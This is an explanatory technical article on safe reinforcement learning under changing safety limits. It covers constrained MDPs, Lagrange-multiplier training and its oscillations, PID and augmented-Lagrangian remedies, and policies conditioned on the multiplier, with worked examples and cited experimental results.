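# Safe reinforcement learning when safety constraints change

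## Safety constraints in reinforcement learning and how they change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints that the agent must meet while it pursues reward. For example, a robot arm must not knock things over, and a car must not hit anything. Most methods fix the constraints before training starts, but outside the laboratory they change. Speed limits differ from road to road, and a machine with worn parts can no longer do what it did when new. Retraining after every change takes time, and the agent may behave unsafely while it learns, so researchers look for agents that can meet changed constraints without retraining.

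### The vehicle and the formal problem

A vehicle may be allowed to drive faster on an empty road than on a crowded street. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly this example to motivate policies that can follow more than one limit. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which here includes the vehicle's position and speed and the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. It then picks an action, such as a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The policy, written π, maps states to actions and is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action; these probabilities are the dynamics. The agent also receives a reward rₜ, such as one point for each metre of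 progress. One run from start to finish is an episode.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Because both the dynamics and the policy involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

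States, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. Nothing in it stops the vehicle from speeding past a school. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard warning: a car can collect high reward by driving fast, and collide more often as a result. A designer could subtract points for danger, but would then have to guess how many points a near miss is worth. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose usual reference is Eitan Altman's book of 1999, keeps danger in a separate account. At each step the agent also receives a cost cₜ, which is never negative: for instance 1 whenever the vehicle is closer to another car than a safe distance, and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a limit d, and the problem becomes:

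maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] over policies π, subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here E stands for the average over episodes and Σ for the sum over time steps. Many papers call d the threshold or the budget. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit.

The discount also applies to cost, so the formal constraint is looser on danger late in an episode than it looks. Yao and colleagues define their problem with discounted costs but measure violations in their experiments with the plain sum over an episode, so the quantity they bound in theory differs slightly from the one they test. The worked examples below use the plain sum.

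### Expected, almost-sure and state-wise constraints

The inequality in the CMDP is an expected constraint, which means it limits an average over episodes. Suppose the vehicle's limit is 10 unsafe steps per episode. A policy that takes no unsafe steps on nine trips out of ten but tailgates for 100 steps on the tenth averages exactly 10, so it satisfies the constraint even though one trip in ten has ten times as many unsafe steps as the limit.

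An almost-sure constraint excludes that policy because it requires the total cost of every episode to stay within the limit with probability one, P( Σ cₜ ≤ d ) = 1. A state-wise constraint applies at every step, requiring the cost to stay below a bound or the vehicle to stay out of a set of unsafe states. A trip with ten unsafe steps meets an almost-sure limit of 10 but violates a state-wise constraint that forbids any unsafe step. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A limit on drops per hour would make no sense there, because one drop ends the task. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise applies its constraint to each run, whereas a CMDP constrains expected performance.

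These formulations are closely related. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven of them and prove which can replace which. An almost-sure limit on the total becomes a limit on each step if the agent tracks how much of the total is left. An expected constraint can also give some assurance about single episodes. If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. An expected limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of any unsafe step in an episode to 1% or less, while a limit of 10 gives no such assurance. The differences disappear when the limit is zero, because a cumulative limit of zero requires every cost to be zero, as Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

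For limits above zero, the choice of constraint involves a tradeoff. Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure formulations usually give more safety and less reward. A claim that a policy "satisfied its constraint" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of constraint was used.

### What can change, and how the agent finds out

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, define a CMDP in which the dynamics, the reward, the cost function and the limit may each differ from one task to the next. Leaving reward aside, the changes look like this for the vehicle:

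| What changes | Example | How the agent finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit, between deployments | One policy serves a motorway fleet and a city fleet | The operator sets the number |
| Limit, between episodes | A night trip allows more than a trip at school hours | The operator supplies the number before the trip |
| Limit, within an episode | The vehicle turns off a main road into a school zone | A sign or map supplies the number on the way |
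| Cost function or unsafe set | Roadworks close a lane | From an announcement or its sensors; failing both, it must infer the change |
| Dynamics | Rain lengthens the braking distance, or other drivers become more aggressive | Usually it must infer the change |

A limit is a number that a person or a rulebook supplies, so it can be given to the agent, and the difficulty is getting the policy to use it. The formal framework allows even a limit that changes during an episode. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive, which they write as a separate limit for each time step.

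Some changes to the unsafe set do not formally change the problem. In one of Coursey and colleagues' benchmarks, a robot arm has to close a drawer, push a button or turn off a faucet without tipping a coffee mug in its way. The mug's position is random in every episode, but the arm observes it. A single CMDP therefore covers every position, and an ordinary policy can learn to avoid the mug if training visited enough of them. Much of the work on changing constraints similarly turns a change into something the policy can observe. This does not directly help when the unsafe set shifts and nothing in the observation reveals it.

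When the dynamics change, the same rule can require different behaviour. Coursey and colleagues built two such benchmarks from simulated running robots, a "half-cheetah" with a front and a back leg and an "ant" with four legs. The robots earn reward for running forward and incur cost above a fixed speed, about 3.2 metres per second for the cheetah and 2.6 for the ant. Every million time steps, the simulation removes or restores limbs, so the robot needs a different gait to make good progress within the same speed limit. The researchers assume that the agent knows when the task has changed, because they wanted to test learning rather than detection.

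Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, drops that assumption. In his driving simulations, a hidden context, which includes traffic density and the aggressiveness of other drivers, stays constant within an episode but changes between episodes. The agent has to infer the context from the first few transitions it observes. A constraint that suited one episode may be unsafe or needlessly strict in the next.

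The cause of a change also matters. Tomashevskiy's survey, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (2026), separates changes that come from outside, such as weather, from changes the agent causes, and allows for mixtures of the two. For example, a vehicle that brakes hard all day wears down its brakes. It could slow that wear by driving differently, but it can only respond to rain.

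### Why a policy trained for one limit fails under another

An ordinary policy does not take the safety limit as an input, so its expected cost in a given environment is fixed, whatever limit the operator sets. Suppose a policy trained with a limit of 25 ends up with an average cost of 25. We would expect this wherever speed increases both reward and danger, because staying below the limit means giving up reward. If the operator then lowers the limit to 10, the policy exceeds it by 15. If the operator raises it to 40, the vehicle drives as before and loses the time it could have saved. A policy that finished training with costs near zero would meet the stricter limit, but only because it was more cautious than its original limit required.

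Training several policies and switching between them requires separate training data for each policy and leaves the limits in between uncovered. Yao and colleagues tried to cover those limits by blending policies. They trained separate policies for limits of 20, 40 and 60, and for any other limit used a weighted combination of the two nearest. They tested the blends at thirteen limits from 10 to 70. On two simple tasks, in which a ball and a car circle inside a safe region, the average violation was between about 3 and 9 units of cost, depending on the training algorithm. On a task with a flying drone, one of the algorithms exceeded the limit by 48 units on average, and by 30 with twice as many trained policies. The same algorithm hardly exceeded the limit at all with an ant robot. Blending sometimes works, but an operator could not predict from these results where it will.

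An agent that continues training after each change can incur safety costs while it learns and forget how to handle earlier conditions. On the half-cheetah, Coursey and colleagues found that constrained policy optimization, a standard safe method, cut the total cost incurred during learning to about 500, from about 7,400 for an algorithm that ignores cost. A physical robot would still have incurred the remaining cost in the real world. The safe method also led to more forgetting. When an earlier condition returned, its reward had dropped by 59% of the range over which it had risen, compared with 24% for the algorithm that ignores cost. Forgetting was milder on the ant, and close to zero for two other safe methods, so retraining does not always cause it.

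### When no action can meet the requirement

Sometimes no policy, however well informed, can satisfy a safety constraint. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by at most 10 metres per second squared, so from a speed v it needs v²/20 metres to stop, which is 5 metres at 10 metres per second and 20 metres at 20 metres per second. If the car is 15 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second, it still satisfies the constraint (distance above zero), but it is certain to crash. Such a state is infeasible, meaning that no sequence of actions from it can keep the constraint satisfied.

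*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term maximum feasible region for the set of all states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint indefinitely. Each policy also has its own feasible region, which is never larger than the maximum and often smaller. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can stop before an obstacle 25 metres away, but it will not if its policy brakes late.

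A change in road conditions or rules can move these borders and leave a car unable to comply. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from an obstacle, can stop on a dry road with 10 metres to spare. If rain halves its braking power, it needs 40 metres and will crash. Even on a dry road, the car needs 35 metres if the required gap rises from zero to 15 metres. Limits on total cost can also become impossible to meet. An agent that has already incurred a cost of 12 cannot comply when its limit drops from 25 to 10, because accumulated cost never goes down. Similarly, no policy can meet a limit of 3 on expected cost on streets where even the most careful policy averages 5.

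In experimental results, a violation just after a change can mean that the policy adapted badly or that no action would have prevented it. An agent that could meet a requirement if it knew about the change at once may be unable to if it takes fifty steps to notice. According to *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing methods generally lack a working criterion for when the environment changes faster than the agent can safely adapt. Looking ahead helps, but a few steps may not be enough. In Yang and colleagues' braking experiments, controllers that checked the constraint only a few steps ahead crashed from starting points where earlier braking would have prevented a crash. Tomashevskiy's system executes a conservative fallback action when it finds no action that passes its checks, but from an infeasible state a fallback can at best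 make the violation less severe.

### Informing the policy and overriding it

Researchers respond to changing constraints in two main ways. One is to give the policy safety information as an extra input. This can be the limit, how much of the limit remains, an estimate of risk, a written rule, or the multiplier that many training methods use to weight the constraint against reward. The policy then learns to act differently for different inputs. The other is to add a shield, a component that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces those that could break the requirement. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) makes a similar distinction between learning a policy under cumulative or probabilistic constraints and enforcing hard constraints at the moment of decision, and its method, LILAC+, adapts the constraints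 at both levels. If nobody announces the change, either approach first needs a way to detect it.

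## Enforcing a fixed limit with a Lagrange multiplier

The usual way to train a policy for one fixed limit is to subtract λ, the Lagrange multiplier, from the reward for each unit of cost. Training adjusts λ until the policy's average cost meets the limit. Several methods for handling limits that change modify this procedure.

### From a limit to a price

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected cost, which must not exceed the limit d. The Lagrangian puts both quantities into one expression:

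L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ makes L as low as we like. If it stays within the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J(π). A policy that maximises this lowest value therefore solves the original problem.

Training reverses the order by fixing λ first and then looking for the best policy, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step. The highest value of L at a given λ is an upper bound on what any compliant policy can earn, and the right multiplier makes that bound as low as possible. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rewriting that explains why reversing the order doesn't change the optimal value. If we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, reward and cost are linear in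 those frequencies. The CMDP then becomes a linear program, for which the lowest bound equals the best compliant reward.

The derivative of L with respect to λ is d − C(π). Lowering the bound therefore means raising λ when cost exceeds the limit and reducing it when there is slack:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes, and the maximum keeps it from going negative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

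### The training loop

Methods that update the policy and the multiplier in turn are called primal-dual methods. One round looks like this:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and average their costs to estimate C(π).
2. Fit two networks, called critics, that predict future reward and future cost from each state. Comparing what followed an action with these predictions gives a reward advantage and a cost advantage, which measure how much more reward and cost the action brought than the policy's usual behaviour.
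3. Change the policy so that actions with a high value of (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) become more likely.
4. Update λ by the rule above.

Step 3 works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. A common choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The combination, PPO-Lagrangian, is a standard baseline.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, keep separate critics for reward and cost because a single critic for r − λc would go out of date whenever λ changed. They also divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, since a large multiplier otherwise causes very large policy updates. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) attributes the unstable training of two Lagrangian baselines on a vehicle-tracking task to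 this effect of large multipliers, though all its results come from a single random seed.

### Two actions at one price

Suppose each episode consists of one choice between "fast", which gives reward 10 and cost 4, and "slow", which gives reward 4 and cost 0. A policy that chooses fast with probability p has an average reward of 4 + 6p and an average cost of 4p. If the limit on average cost is 2, the best policy has p = 0.5 and an average reward of 7.

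The Lagrangian is 4 + 6p − λ(4p − d), which rearranges to 4 + λd + p(6 − 4λ). If λ is below 1.5, the bracket is positive and always choosing fast is best. If λ is above 1.5, always choosing slow is best. At exactly 1.5 the actions tie, because fast is worth 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4, the same as slow. The upper bound is lowest at this tie, whatever the limit between 0 and 4:

| Limit d | Best probability of fast | Reward | Best multiplier |
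|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

The multiplier is the reward gained per extra unit of allowed cost, here 1.5 units. It does not determine which policy suits which limit, because at λ = 1.5 every value of p scores equally well, including p = 1, which has a cost of 4. In tasks where each further cut in cost gives up more reward than the last, different limits do have different multipliers. But ties are common enough in CMDPs that, as Lu and colleagues point out, the optimal policy is generally random.

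An almost-sure limit of 2 would rule out fast altogether and reduce the reward to 4.

### Why training oscillates

Suppose the limit is again 2, λ starts at 0, η = 0.1, and each round finds the best policy for the current λ. In each of the first eight rounds, the policy chooses fast, the cost is 4, and λ rises by 0.2, until it reaches 1.6. The policy then switches to slow, the cost drops to 0, and λ falls to 1.4, which makes fast the better choice again. From then on, the cost alternates between 4 and 0. It averages 2, the limit, but none of the policies has a cost of 2.

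The usual convergence guarantees for primal-dual methods have the same gap. According to Lu and colleagues, they hold for a mixture that draws at random from all the policies produced during training. Storing all those policies takes a lot of memory, and any one of them may violate the limit badly, so practitioners deploy the last policy, which the guarantees don't cover.

A neural network policy changes gradually and does not jump, but it can still oscillate. Let p move in the direction that improves the Lagrangian, at a speed set by a constant a, and treat training as continuous. Primes denote rates of change:

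p′ = a(6 − 4λ) and λ′ = η(4p − 2), which together give p″ = −16aη(p − 0.5)

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The probability swings around 0.5 and never settles, because λ adds up past violations. It keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks when cost has come back down to the limit. λ is then too high, so cost keeps falling, and λ comes down only after a period of needless caution.

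Control engineers call a correction that accumulates past errors integral control. Stooke and colleagues saw its characteristic lag when training a simulated four-legged robot, where the multiplier trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle. In most real problems, the curvature of the reward and cost provides some damping, so the oscillations may die out, but the policy can violate the constraint many times before they do. Convergence proofs typically require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which makes this problem worse in practice.

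### Damping with PID control

Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the multiplier, which turns integral control into proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest increase in cost)

The excess is C(π) − d, and the three K's are gains that the designer chooses. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method. The proportional term responds to a violation immediately and disappears when the violation ends. In the two-action example, it adds −16aK_P p′ to the equation for p″, which acts as friction because it opposes the current movement. The derivative term responds to rising cost even before the cost reaches the limit. The accumulated term is still needed because a small violation could persist indefinitely without it.

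The researchers tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals or press buttons among hazards. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation in cost and kept rewards high over a wide range of settings. Raising the integral gain alone also removed the oscillation but reduced reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding the derivative term prevented cost from overshooting in one of the harder tasks.

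PID control has more settings to tune. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor benchmark, warns that too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate and too small a gain makes it adjust slowly. The right gains also depend on the units of reward. If fast and slow earned rewards of 100 and 40, the tie would occur at λ = 15, and every gain would need to be ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the reward gradient. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, still found controller-based methods less consistently stable than ordinary Lagrangian or trust-region updates.

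Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, try to reduce the tuning with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC continuously estimates everything that moves the cost, including noise and the policy's own changes, and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. On a simulated race car with TRPO as the base algorithm, the share of training spent above the limit fell from 64% with the plain update to 49% with PID and 34% with ADRC. With TD3, the shares were 75%, 73% and 71%. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the base algorithm, and even the best version broke the limit for about a third of training.

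### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian leaves the accumulated multiplier in place and adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective. In the policy update, the effective price of cost becomes

max(0, λ + ρ (C(π) − d))

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1.5, ρ = 0.5 and a limit of 2, a policy with cost 4 faces a price of 2.5, and a policy with cost 0 faces a price of 0.5. The first has a reason to slow down and the second to speed up. The tie from the two-action example disappears: at λ = 1.5 the best policy is now the one whose cost equals the limit, so p = 0.5 when d = 2 and p = 0.25 when d = 1. The penalty also supplies the same kind of friction as proportional control.

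Lu and colleagues prove that this approach gives a guarantee for the last policy, which is the one people deploy. For problems with finitely many states and actions, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy-gradient evaluations, so halving the error could take 64 times as many. On larger robot tasks, their method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization, so the advance is mainly theoretical.

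*Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the penalty helps during training. It compares the same agent trained with and without the penalty, five times each, on three simulated robots with a cost limit of 10. Both versions used proportional-integral control, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect. On a two-legged walker, the highest cost during training was 126 with the penalty and 444 without it. On a humanoid, the peaks were 82 and 147, and all five final policies met the limit with the penalty, while four of five did without it. The final policies were good, but a peak of 126 under a limit of 10 would be unacceptable on a physical robot.

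Results can also differ between laboratories. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) combines an augmented Lagrangian with a policy that generates actions by removing noise step by step, and reports better stability and safety than its baselines. When Li and colleagues ran that method on seven tasks, its average final cost exceeded the limit on four of them.

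Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, scale the penalty by how sensitive cost is to changes in the policy. Where a small change in the network alters cost sharply, a strong correction would overshoot, so their method corrects more gently. They compared twelve methods on nine tasks with a limit of 25 and five training runs per method. Four of the tasks show how mixed the picture is (reward first, cost in brackets):

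| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Point robot, buttons | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| Point robot, goals | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |

PID control did much better than the plain update on the two running robots and much worse on the two navigation tasks. CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four, two of them by less than one unit. On the half-cheetah, though, CSPO stayed well below the limit and got far less reward than PID.

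### A separate multiplier for every state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state. That suits a limit on average cost, but under a state-wise constraint each state in theory needs its own multiplier. Continuous state spaces would require infinitely many multipliers, so researchers train a multiplier network that takes the state as input and outputs the multiplier for that state.

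These multiplier networks tend to oscillate even more than a single multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. Raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it at nearby safe states, because the network generalises. Once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the hazard drops out of the training data, so the network can stop assigning a high multiplier there.

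Their method, ALaM, adds the quadratic penalty and changes how the multiplier network learns. The usual approach adjusts the network's weights in the direction of the violation, which can change the multiplier at a given state by an unpredictable amount. ALaM instead calculates a target multiplier for each sampled state, max(0, λ + ρF), where F is the predicted future cost from that state, and then fits the network to those targets. In eight simulated tasks with five runs each, ALaM trained more steadily than a standard multiplier network and balanced reward and cost better than the other methods tested. Replacing the fitting step with the usual update brought back some of the oscillation. The convergence proof is less reassuring because it assumes that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy and that the networks fit their targets exactly.

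The learned multipliers made physical sense, rising around obstacles as a robot sped up and needed more room to brake. At high speed, an ordinary multiplier network gave almost every location a high multiplier.

It is less clear whether the extra network is worth the added complexity. *EigenSafe* (2025) derives a multiplier that should depend on both state and action, but its implementation uses a single number, which grew large enough to enforce the constraint. Zhang and colleagues would object that a single large multiplier makes the policy too cautious where there is no danger. Both could be right, because a large multiplier can keep the agent safe and still reduce its reward.

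### When the limit moves

Suppose the limit drops from 3 to 1 during training, after the two-action policy has settled at p = 0.75. The best multiplier is still 1.5, but λ has to rise temporarily to move the policy to p = 0.25. With the plain update, λ rises, p falls past 0.25 to zero, and oscillation begins again. In tasks where the stricter limit also needs a higher multiplier, λ has to rise further. With η = 0.01 and an excess of 15, it rises by 0.15 per update, and each update takes a whole batch of episodes. Regret bounds can cap the total loss from this lag when a CMDP drifts slowly, but they do not make a sudden change safe.

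If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising with every update. When the limit later returns to a reachable level, the agent stays too cautious until λ has come back down. Implementations can cap λ to reduce this effect.

If the change is planned, tightening the limit gradually can help. Zhang and colleagues' ADRC method starts with a target equal to the policy's current cost and moves it smoothly down to the final limit. On the race-car task with PPO, removing this moving target raised the share of training spent in violation from 33% to 65%. Tightening too quickly also raised it, from about 33% at the two slowest speeds to 63% at the fastest. With TRPO, the speed mattered much less. The final limit stayed the same throughout these runs, so the results are relevant to approaching a known limit but give little evidence about coping with an unexpected one.

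The multiplier has no effect after training. Stooke and colleagues' algorithm returns only the policy, and the multiplier is usually discarded. Saving it would not help the two-action policy adapt to a new limit, because the multiplier is 1.5 for every limit and the policy does not take it as an input. Stooke and colleagues trained a separate policy for each limit they studied, as did Belouadah and colleagues. An operator who wants to keep adjusting the multiplier after deployment needs a policy that takes it as an input.

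## Giving the policy the multiplier as an input

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proposed policies that take the multiplier as an input. The paper mainly addresses constrained problems in which no fixed weighting of reward and cost leads to the best policy, even when the limit stays the same. Because training does not use the limit, the method is also useful when the limit changes.

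### A task that no fixed weighting solves

The counterexample is a small monitoring task with three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0, the agent must move to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2, it can stay or go back to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. The requirements for R1 and R2 are minimums rather than limits on cost, but the mathematics is the same with the signs reversed.

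The solution is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a coin at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

If weights replace the requirements, a step in R0 earns 1, a step in R1 earns λ₁ and a step in R2 earns λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R0 as often as it can, which is every other step. That leaves half its time for R1 and R2, which together need two thirds. If either weight is above 1, the agent settles in the region with the larger weight and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal, including the coin toss.

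This is the same kind of tie as the one between fast and slow at λ = 1.5, and the difficulty is general. An unconstrained Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. So whenever only random policies solve the constrained problem, the right multiplier must produce a tie.

### Training over many multipliers

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train one policy π(s, λ) that receives both the state and the multiplier. During training, they sample many values of λ and reward the agent with r − λ(c − d) at each step. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train this policy. The term λd is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which action is best, and the trained policy doesn't depend on the limit d.

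The limit comes in during operation:

1. Choose a starting multiplier, usually zero.
2. Run the policy for a block of steps with λ held constant.
3. Measure the average cost over the block, and update the multiplier by the same rule as in ordinary training.
4. Repeat for as long as the agent operates.

The network's weights stay frozen throughout. The multiplier moves, and the policy switches between behaviours it has already learned.

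An operator could instead keep ordinary primal-dual training running after deployment, but the network would have to relearn its behaviour each time the multiplier changed. When the researchers tried this on the monitoring task, the policy responded about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier crossed the switching point. The policy with the multiplier as an input switched in the same round as the crossing. The step sizes in the two runs were very different, so the figures show where the delay comes from but don't measure a speed-up.

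### The fast/slow example with a moving multiplier

In the earlier example, fast gives reward 10 and cost 4, and slow gives reward 4 and cost 0, so a policy trained over many multipliers goes fast when λ is below 1.5 and slow otherwise. If each block is one episode, η = 0.1, and the limit on average cost is 2, a multiplier that starts at zero moves as it did in ordinary training. It reaches 1.6 after eight fast episodes and then alternates between 1.4 and 1.6, so the agent goes fast half the time from then on.

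In training this alternation was a defect, because practitioners deploy only the last policy. Here it continues in operation and produces the right mixture.

Suppose the operator now cuts the limit to 1. A fast episode raises λ by 0.3 and a slow one lowers it by only 0.1, so the agent falls into a cycle of four episodes:

| λ before the episode | Action | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Fast | 4 | +0.3 |
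| 1.7 | Slow | 0 | −0.1 |
| 1.6 | Slow | 0 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 | Slow | 0 | −0.1 |

The share of fast episodes falls to a quarter without retraining. The average cost is then 1, and the average reward is 5.5, the highest possible under the new limit.

We can derive this without tracing the cycle. As long as λ stays above zero, adding up N updates gives

λ_N − λ₀ = η (total cost − N d)

and therefore

average cost = d + (λ_N − λ₀) / (ηN)

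The multiplier rises by η(4 − d) when it is below 1.5 and falls by ηd otherwise. Once it gets near 1.5, it stays within a band of width 4η. The last term is then smaller than 4/N, so the average cost approaches d. Each fast episode has a cost of 4, so the share of fast episodes approaches d/4, which is a half when d = 2 and a quarter when d = 1.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The general proof also depends on the multiplier staying bounded. If the average cost remained above the limit by some fixed amount, λ would grow forever. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this can't happen, because a large multiplier makes the policy cut its cost, which brings the multiplier back down. They conclude that, with probability one, the average over an infinitely long run meets every requirement. The expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount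 by which a single step can differ from its requirement. With d = 2, the fast/slow example has B = 2, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.2 from the optimum of 7, though the actual loss is zero.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Some policy satisfies every requirement with room to spare.
- The costs at each step are bounded.
- The average measured in each block is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average.

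The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because each block starts in whatever state the previous behaviour led to. A second proof replaces it with the assumptions that the blocks are sufficiently long and that the Lagrangian meets a technical condition. The trained policy must also be the best one for every multiplier that comes up, which a neural network achieves only approximately.

The theorem covers a fixed limit. But its argument works from any starting multiplier, so it applies again after the limit changes, provided the new limit is feasible and stays in place long enough.

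In the original experiment, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. This was a fairly easy test, since the requirements took up only half of the agent's time and it had no other reward to pursue.

### A long-run average says little about one episode

"With probability one" refers here to the average over an endless run, not to each episode. *Saute RL* (2022), which aims at almost-sure constraints on each episode, says it is unclear whether this method trains a policy that satisfies one. In the fast/slow example it doesn't, because every fast episode has a cost of 4, which exceeds the limit whether it is 2 or 1. The method is much better suited to limiting energy use or average delay than to limiting collisions.

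The multiplier also takes time to adjust. According to the formula above, λ rises by an amount Δ only after the agent has exceeded the limit by a total of Δ/η. In the example, the eight fast episodes at the start incur 16 units more cost than the limit allows, and the agent never makes up for this excess. Cutting the limit from 2 to 1 caused no such delay because the best multiplier is 1.5 for both. If the stricter limit had needed a multiplier of 3, the agent would have had to exceed it by about 15 units in total before settling. A larger η reduces this excess but makes the multiplier swing more widely.

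The multiplier can also fall too far. Suppose a vehicle drives on empty roads for so long that λ drops to zero. When it returns to traffic, its policy gives no weight to safety until enough cost has built up to raise λ again. Because λ cannot go below zero, more time on empty roads at least doesn't lengthen this delay.

*Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the slow start. The policy sets transmission power in a wireless network where each user needs a minimum data rate. A second neural network predicts a good starting multiplier from the layout of the wireless network. This prediction substantially shortens the initial period of poor and possibly infeasible behaviour.

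If λ starts at zero and never hits the floor, λ/η equals the cost incurred so far in excess of the limit. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) give the policy this excess directly and make the penalty on further violations a fixed function of it. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the total violation over T steps grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average violation shrinks towards zero. The excess is tracked over the whole run, while the remaining budget covers a single episode.

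### Multipliers outside the trained range

Suppose training covered only multipliers between 0 and 1. Going fast is better throughout that range, so training doesn't teach the network to go slow. In operation, λ climbs past 1.5, where the network's behavior is unknown. If it keeps going fast, the cost stays at 4, λ rises without bound, and the guarantee fails. Capping λ at 1 would keep the input within the training range, but the agent would then always go fast.

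A very wide training range has a drawback too, because much of the training goes to behaviour that no operator wants. Uslu and colleagues therefore trained on multipliers that occur when the update rule runs, which worked better than sampling uniformly from a fixed range.

### Several agents under one limit

When many agents share a limit, each one has to work out how much of it to use. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies this problem. In its main simulation, seven buildings with solar panels and batteries try to minimise their electricity bills while keeping their combined average draw from the grid below 27% of peak demand. A second multiplier in each building ensures that it eventually meets its own demand.

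The researchers trained only two policies, one for ordinary buildings and one for buildings with double the demand. In operation, each building keeps its own copy of the shared multiplier. At every time step, it compares its consumption with an equal share of the limit, updates its copy, and then moves the copy towards the average of its neighbours' copies.

Without this exchange, the two high-demand buildings could not keep to an equal share, and their multipliers rose to the cap of 15. Total consumption stayed within the limit only because the buildings kept postponing demand, so the problem would not have been visible from the constraint alone. With the exchange, the multipliers converged and the backlog of unmet demand stopped growing.

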